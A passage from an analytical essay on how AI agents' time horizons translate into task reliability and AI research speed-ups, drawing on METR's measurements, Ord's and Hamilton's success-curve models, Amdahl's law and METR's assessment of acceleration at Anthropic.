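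Mythos isn't unusual in this. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 0.54 and 0.69. At those slopes, one doubling would raise a 50% success rate to between 63% and 67%.

At Mythos's slope, a single doubling adds at most about 15 percentage points to the success rate on a task of any length. That is much less than people might expect from the word "doubling", but it is still useful. If an expert has to check every attempt, going from 50% to 64% cuts the average number of checks per success by 22%.

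### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The chance of success is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's horizon, which works like a half-life. An agent succeeds 50% of the time on a task as long as its horizon, 25% on one twice as long, and 12.5% on one three times as long.

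Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by taking it one day at a time. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Doubling the horizon halves the failure rate per minute, so the new chance of success on a task is the square root of the old one. A 50% chance rises to 71%, compared with 64% on METR's curve. Going from 50% to 90% takes about 2.7 doublings, and reaching 99% takes about 6.1.

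The two models differ because METR fits the slope of the curve to the data, while Ord assumes a constant failure rate, which fixes the curve's shape. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Mythos that would be at least 5.2 hours, well above METR's estimate of 3.1 hours. Agents seem to fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts.

Hamilton (2026) looked for the reason by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which researchers use to study how the risk of death or breakdown changes with age. The curve adds a number, *k*, to Ord's formula, so that the probability of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, so an agent that gets through the early part of a task is apparently less likely to fail in the next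 part.

This convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all, and that *k* is around 0.6 for most of them.

The falling rate may partly come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and nine hours on the other half. It would succeed on 46% of three-hour tasks and 32% of six-hour tasks. If one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would succeed on only 21% at six hours (0.46²). The failure rate appears to fall, even though it is constant for each kind of task, because most successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

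Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve both seem to describe the data better than a constant rate does, but neither is clearly better than the other. Each fitted seven of the models better than the other did. In March, METR (2026) tested several curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The two curves did similarly well, and the best predictions came from a version of METR's curve that gave every model the same slope. For Claude Opus 4.6, that version gives an 80% horizon about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.58, almost the same as for Mythos.

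The table applies the three curves to an agent whose 50% horizon goes from 16 hours to 32.

| Task length | METR's curve (b = 0.59) | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 92% → 94% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% → 88% | 87% → 94% | 77% → 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% → 64% | 50% → 71% | 50% → 63% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 12% → 20% | 0.07% → 2.7% | 6% → 15% |
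| Doublings to reach 90% on the 16-hour task | 3.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Doublings to reach 99% on the 16-hour task | 7.8 | 6.1 | 10.2 |

The month-long row extrapolates far beyond the data, since METR's collection had no task longer than 30 hours. The curves differ most in this row, but under all of them the agent would still fail at least four times out of five after the doubling.

### High reliability takes many doublings

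Even if each doubling halved the failure rate on a task, it would take 5.6 doublings to get from 50% failure to 1%. On METR's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes, and one more doubling would raise that to eight. On the Weibull curve, the same agent starts at less than a minute. Ord compared the two curves on existing models and found that the 99% horizons they give could differ by a factor of 20. He called such horizons "deeply uncertain".

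Measuring a 99% horizon directly would be difficult. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that it would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length. Nearly all would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

This much reliability is necessary only for research tasks where failures are serious and hard to spot. METR thinks some of these tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%.

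Experts don't reach 99% on these tasks either. On the two harder sets in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that horizons at a fixed success rate understate progress towards human level, because people's success also falls as tasks get longer. Ord reads the human results as showing that people succeeded a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. METR's curve would give Mythos about 56% at that length. The human figure is probably too low, since METR says its contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But the comparison suggests that on tidy software tasks, AI may need few or no further doublings to match the people METR hired.

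### How long a doubling takes

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 update, which included models up to Claude Opus 4.5, estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The estimates with later start dates show faster growth but are based on fewer models.

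The newest estimate comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal's figures are second-hand, and results from the new tasks may not be comparable with those from the old ones.

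The table combines the doubling times with METR's curve, for a task that an agent now completes half the time.

| Doubling time | Data | Time to reach 64% | Time to reach 90% | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, to late 2025 | 3 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update, as reported | 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, to late 2025 | 4 months | 16 months | 34 months |
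| 196 days | Models since 2019, to late 2025 | 6 months | 24 months | 51 months |

One doubling would improve an agent's success on a task only a little, but several could happen in the time a typical PhD takes. At the recent pace, ordinary progress could make an agent quite reliable within about a year at a task it now fails half the time.

Forecasters have tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. If Astra's horizon is a 40-hour week, it is near the top of her range.

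Individual values near the top of the scale are much less certain than the trend. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228 tasks it used until November, so the figure for Mythos is best read as a lower bound. Only 31 of those tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

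The estimated horizon also depends on the method. METR's standard method gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the change raised the model's success rate. This can happen because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve of success against task length, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the original estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, and also adjusting for errors in the task lengths reduced it to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original figure for the same model. An apparent doubling between two leading models could therefore be measurement error, but a trend over many doublings is much harder to explain that way.

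### How long a horizon would an automated coder need?

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses horizons to forecast when companies will have an "automated coder". The forecast depends on how long a horizon such a system would need and how quickly horizons will grow. Nobody has seen an automated coder, so AI Futures has to use its judgement to set the required length.

If expert-level research required an 80% horizon of one working month, getting there from Mythos's 3.1 hours would take 5.8 doublings, or about 21 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. A requirement of one working year (2,000 hours) would take 9.3 doublings, or 34 months. Making the requirement ten times longer adds only 3.3 doublings, about a year at that pace, so even a large error in the required horizon need not change the date much.

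A change in the pace of doubling matters more. AI Futures' model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and ten are needed. If every doubling takes the same time, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64 months. METR warned in its January note that there is little data on this parameter, and that changing it can move AI Futures' date for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

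Horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially before an AI could equal people at tasks of every length, because such an AI would have no finite horizon on a scale that compares it with people. This argument gives little indication of when the faster growth would start. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically before 2030.

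Doubling the horizon would not double the share of work that AI can take over. METR points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. A longer horizon also would not by itself relieve the shortage of reviewers that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into with their agents.

### Untidy work and unclear scores

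METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But success rose at a similar pace on both. If messy work required a capability that ordinary progress couldn't supply, progress on the messier tasks should have levelled off, and it hadn't by early 2025. But even the messiest of these tasks were ones a program could mark.

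Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of five to seven doublings.

Records from inside companies partly support the benchmark trend. OpenAI's unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On METR's curve with Mythos's slope, that rise equals about 1.8 doublings in seven months, or one every 3.9 months, which is close to METR's pace. However, Naam calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. His estimate of 16 minutes for October is also three and a half doublings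 below Mythos's 80% horizon. The models and the criteria for success differ, but this gap roughly indicates how much easier benchmark tasks are than real ones.

Extrapolation is least reliable on tasks that have no clear score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A success rate of zero gives no horizon to double, and it doesn't show whether the models were close. The evaluation-design result would also be more informative with a comparison to evaluations designed by people, many of which might not be useful to METR either.

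### A gap that horizons might not reveal

Growing time horizons are good evidence against some candidates for a missing capability. METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other, as when somebody debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. If agents lost track of their work after a few hours, their horizons would stop growing at that length, but so far they have grown past it.

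The kinds of failure have also changed. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 attempts, and o1 did so in two. Cases of giving up too early rose from eight to 16, but o1 was failing at harder tasks, so this doesn't show that it had become more likely to give up. Still, research agents in 2026 stop while they have time and money left, so giving up early is a better candidate for a persistent weakness than repeating failed actions.

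Hamilton's analysis may show that models also lack some of people's ability to recover from mistakes, which Bengio and colleagues list as a weakness of leading systems in longer workflows. People had a *k* of about 0.37, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, which means that people's failure rate falls faster as a task goes on. At *k* = 0.6, an agent would complete 9% of tasks eight times as long as its horizon. A person with the same horizon would complete 22%, though the person would do worse on very short tasks. More capable models failed less often overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value. However, the human results combine people of different skill, which by itself would make *k* look lower. Hamilton also warns that the data are limited, and METR's curve fits them about as well without any such explanation.

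Time horizons are worst at showing a lack of on-the-job learning, because METR's human contractors also started each task without knowing the project. On issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers to fix the same issues. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

On these issues, knowing the project helped as much as 2.3 to 4.2 doublings would. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ordinary progress would close that gap in 8 to 15 months, even if models never learned to retain what they experience. But it would only make up for knowledge that a capable newcomer can work out from the code, not knowledge that nobody wrote down.

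## How task success turns into research progress

On METR's curve, doubling an agent's time horizon raises a 50% chance of success to 64%. Research speeds up by less, because it also includes work the agent can't do, experiments that take time to run, and results that people have to check.

### The work that does not get faster

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much extra processors speed up a program, and it applies to any job that speeds up only in part. If a share *f* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the speed-up for the whole job is:

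speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The denominator is the time the job now takes as a share of the time it took before. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project 10 times faster. That part shrinks to 8% of the original time and the other 20% is unchanged, so the project takes 28% of the time and runs 3.6 times faster. Making the same 80% 20 times faster raises the overall speedup only to 4.2, and an infinitely fast AI would raise it to 5. Making 90% of the work 10 times faster gives an overall speedup of 5.3.

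A small human task can therefore become a bottleneck once the other work speeds up. In the last example, people still do 10% of the original work, but it now takes up 53% of the total time (0.10 / 0.19). If that 10% is research judgement, AI's lack of it would have mattered little while the other work was slow.

The share *f* has to be a share of time, not of tasks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many people think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose a tree has 50 low apples that take a person one minute each to pick and 50 high ones that take five. A robot that picks all the low apples picks half the apples but saves only 50 of the 300 minutes, a speed-up of 1.2.

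Failed attempts also take time. Suppose researchers can hand over 80% of their work to an agent. For each task they hand over, they spend 10% of the time they would have needed to do it themselves writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, they do the task themselves. The table shows how a better agent would help them, based on METR's curve.

| Agent's success rate | Doublings of its horizon | Researchers' time, compared with no agent | Speed-up |
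|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 64% | 1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 100% | — | 28% | 3.6 |

One doubling of the horizon makes these researchers about 20% faster. The true gain could be larger, because a longer horizon would also let them give the agent work they now do themselves. It would be smaller if the agent's failures were hard to spot.

### Ideas also need computing power

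*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An agent can write the code for an experiment quickly, but the chips still take just as long to run it. If a company has ten times as much research labour but the same number of chips, many of its ideas will have to wait to be tested.

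Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The Cobb–Douglas function is a common choice:

progress = labour^a × computing^(1 − a)

If the two inputs matter equally, *a* is 0.5. Doubling labour then multiplies progress by √2, or about 1.41, and doubling progress takes four times the labour. This function assumes that more labour can always partly make up for scarce computing power, for example through better-designed experiments.

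A stricter function puts a ceiling on how far labour can do this:

progress = 1 / (a / labour + (1 − a) / computing)

If computing power stays at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, where *a* is the share of the work and labour is the speed. The table compares both functions with two extreme cases. All four use equal weights and no extra computing power.

| Labour multiplied by | Labour replaces computing freely | Cobb–Douglas | Stricter function | Fixed proportions |
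|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Any number | No limit | No limit | At most 2 | 1 |

With a twelvefold increase in labour, progress could be anything from unchanged to 6.5 times faster, so the choice of function matters more than the exact productivity figure. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. An AI that predicts this well saves computing power by letting researchers skip experiments that would probably fail. But in Kanke's study, the agents' rankings of their own ideas were little better than the order in which they had written them down.

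In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a Cobb–Douglas function to estimate how much faster researchers must work for a company's models to improve twice as fast. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to make up the difference. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to algorithms having supplied two-thirds to half of the original growth. She widens this range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty. With equal weights in the function, labour has to rise by the square of that, a factor of 4–9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the required increase is currently about tenfold.

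The same steps in reverse show the effect of doubling the horizon once. In the earlier example, that doubling raised the researchers' speed-up from 1.5 to 1.8. Algorithms would then improve 1.33 times as fast as without an agent, instead of 1.21 times. If algorithms supply half of all growth, the models as a whole would improve 1.16 times as fast, instead of 1.11 times.

| What one doubling changes | Increase |
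|---|---|
| The agent's success rate on the task | 28% |
| The researchers' speed | 20% |
| The pace of algorithmic progress | 9% |
| The pace at which models improve | 5% |

These percentages depend on assumed values, but the gain gets smaller at each step under any similar assumptions. Still, the 3.8 doublings that take the agent to 90% success would together make models improve 1.33 times as fast as they would without an agent. At the recent pace of growth in METR's time horizons, those doublings would take about a year.

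### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence about the actual pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

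METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses the benchmarks.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
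| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier one because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

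Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when METR includes other companies. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which could make the comparison between companies misleading.

Public models show much less acceleration. On Epoch AI's own index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year Epoch measured from September 2024. Anthropic's unreleased models may explain part of the difference. A company can also improve faster than the field for a while by catching up with rivals, and METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

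Two other explanations fit less well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, a gain that might not repeat. However, METR is confident that training compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration over the year.

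Like other benchmarks, the AECI is limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but is unsure how well it applies to more complex work. METR, however, also saw signs that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

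METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, then without AI's contribution Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. According to Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

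Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That is double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

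Earlier surveys give more reason for caution. In May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The gap makes sense if people use the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who can make ten charts in the time of one will make more charts, but the extra ones will usually matter less. METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

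Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter definition of such productivity claims. AI makes staff four times as productive if their company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools and instead have every technical employee fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. Redwood Research thought an earlier model was very unlikely to have produced a fourfold gain by this definition.

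Twelvefold individual gains are compatible with a doubling of the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work becomes twelve times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or just under half, of the original time, which makes it 2.0 times as fast. The 55% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real share.

Both figures could also be right if AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at everything. On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would then improve about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithmic gains account for half of all growth, models would improve about 2.2 times as fast, or somewhat less once the easy ideas run out. We therefore can't tell from a doubled pace whether the staff are exaggerating.

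If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's 80% share, a shortage of computing power holds researchers back less than the stricter production function with equal weights implies. Under that function, unlimited labour could only double algorithmic progress. Models would then improve at most 1.5 times as fast if half their growth came from algorithms, or 1.7 times as fast if two-thirds did.

In September, Anthropic reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, Claude would also have to make researchers about 1.5 times as fast at the other 74%. This fits what staff told METR,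 that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

The index is only a rough guide to *f* in Amdahl's law, because *f* is a share of the time the work took before AI. Claude may now lead many projects that nobody would have bothered with earlier, and these would raise the index without saving researchers any time.

### More code, few more releases

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as on average between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

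Kwa (2026), who led METR's original study of time horizons, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. He concluded that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. For instance, in a Cobb–Douglas function where code has a weight of one-third, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful, since an agent may write 300 lines where a person would have written 100. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

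In ordinary software work, much of the extra code written with AI does not turn into products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. A July report by He and colleagues also found far more code but few more releases.

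Amdahl's law can produce numbers like these. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases become 1.3 times as frequent. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree on it. Even if coding were instant, releases would be only 56% more frequent.

These studies are weaker evidence about AI laboratories. Developers may use the extra code to improve existing products, and releases may catch up later. Anthropic also measures progress by how capable its models are, which doesn't depend on how often products ship. But the pattern is a good reason not to assume that eight times as much code means eight times as much research.

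Naam applies a similar argument to the laboratories. In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he read OpenAI's records as showing no improvement on real research tasks. OpenAI's later figures weaken that reading, because its agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, although OpenAI changed its method in between. Naam's broader objection, that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work, also applies to METR's result. Agents' scores on the AECI can rise twice as fast without the agents improving twice as fast at open-ended projects like those they failed in the shadow evaluations.

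### Which bottlenecks METR looked for

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this conclusion and changed its view of these limits several times during the assessment.

This finding concerns the inputs to research at one company for one year. It doesn't rule out bottlenecks, including an ability that AI lacks and people supply. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. There were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

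Research can speed up while AI lacks an important ability, because people can supply it. If the work people still do takes 20% of the original time, research can become up to five times faster, so a doubling in speed wouldn't reveal the limit. Outsiders could detect the limit sooner by tracking how researchers spend their hours, one of the measures Chan and colleagues recommend. If AI lacks judgement, researchers would probably spend a growing share of their time choosing projects and interpreting results as agents take over the rest.

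Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts this drawback but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

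Anthropic's own estimates were moving in the same direction. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had also become less confident in that assessment because its tests were getting too easy for its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

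The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She interprets METR's report to mean that it already has. The AECI alone can't show whether progress has doubled, because its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2.

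McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the three most useful things for AI companies to disclose: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Of the three, the last would be the most direct evidence on whether people still supply something that AI lacks.

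### Whether acceleration can sustain itself

If faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, the pace could keep rising without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would happen.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Higher efficiency changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also produces more capable AI, which helps researchers find it.

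The model measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes the next improvements 0.4% larger because researchers can build on it, and another 0.4% larger because the AI is more helpful. The total elasticity is then 0.8. Improvements grow more slowly than efficiency, so percentage growth in efficiency slows unless the company adds people or chips. If the AI's contribution were 0.7 instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would keep accelerating. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where AI played no such role, the elasticity has been well below 1.

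Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% a point since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 15 points in a year, a gain of 9% a point makes research 3.6 times as productive, compared with 8.1 times at 15%. By this estimate, AI research was still well short of the threshold in September, although the gain per point has been rising recently. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the same problems as staff surveys.

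METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't contradict this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can also start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Its speed at one date is therefore weak evidence of whether progress has crossed the threshold where it amplifies itself.

Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it might not compound, because by her own calculation AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. In a METR note (2026), two people who co-wrote the economists' paper list what could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data and computing power, and AI that improves at research without improving elsewhere. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming,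 and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A lack of judgement could also stop it. Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" as a reason AI agents might help with only some parts of research. Companies can add agents far faster than they can hire and train researchers, so a fixed need for human judgement would make each additional agent less useful. The elasticity would then fall as AI spread, even if it had briefly been above 1.
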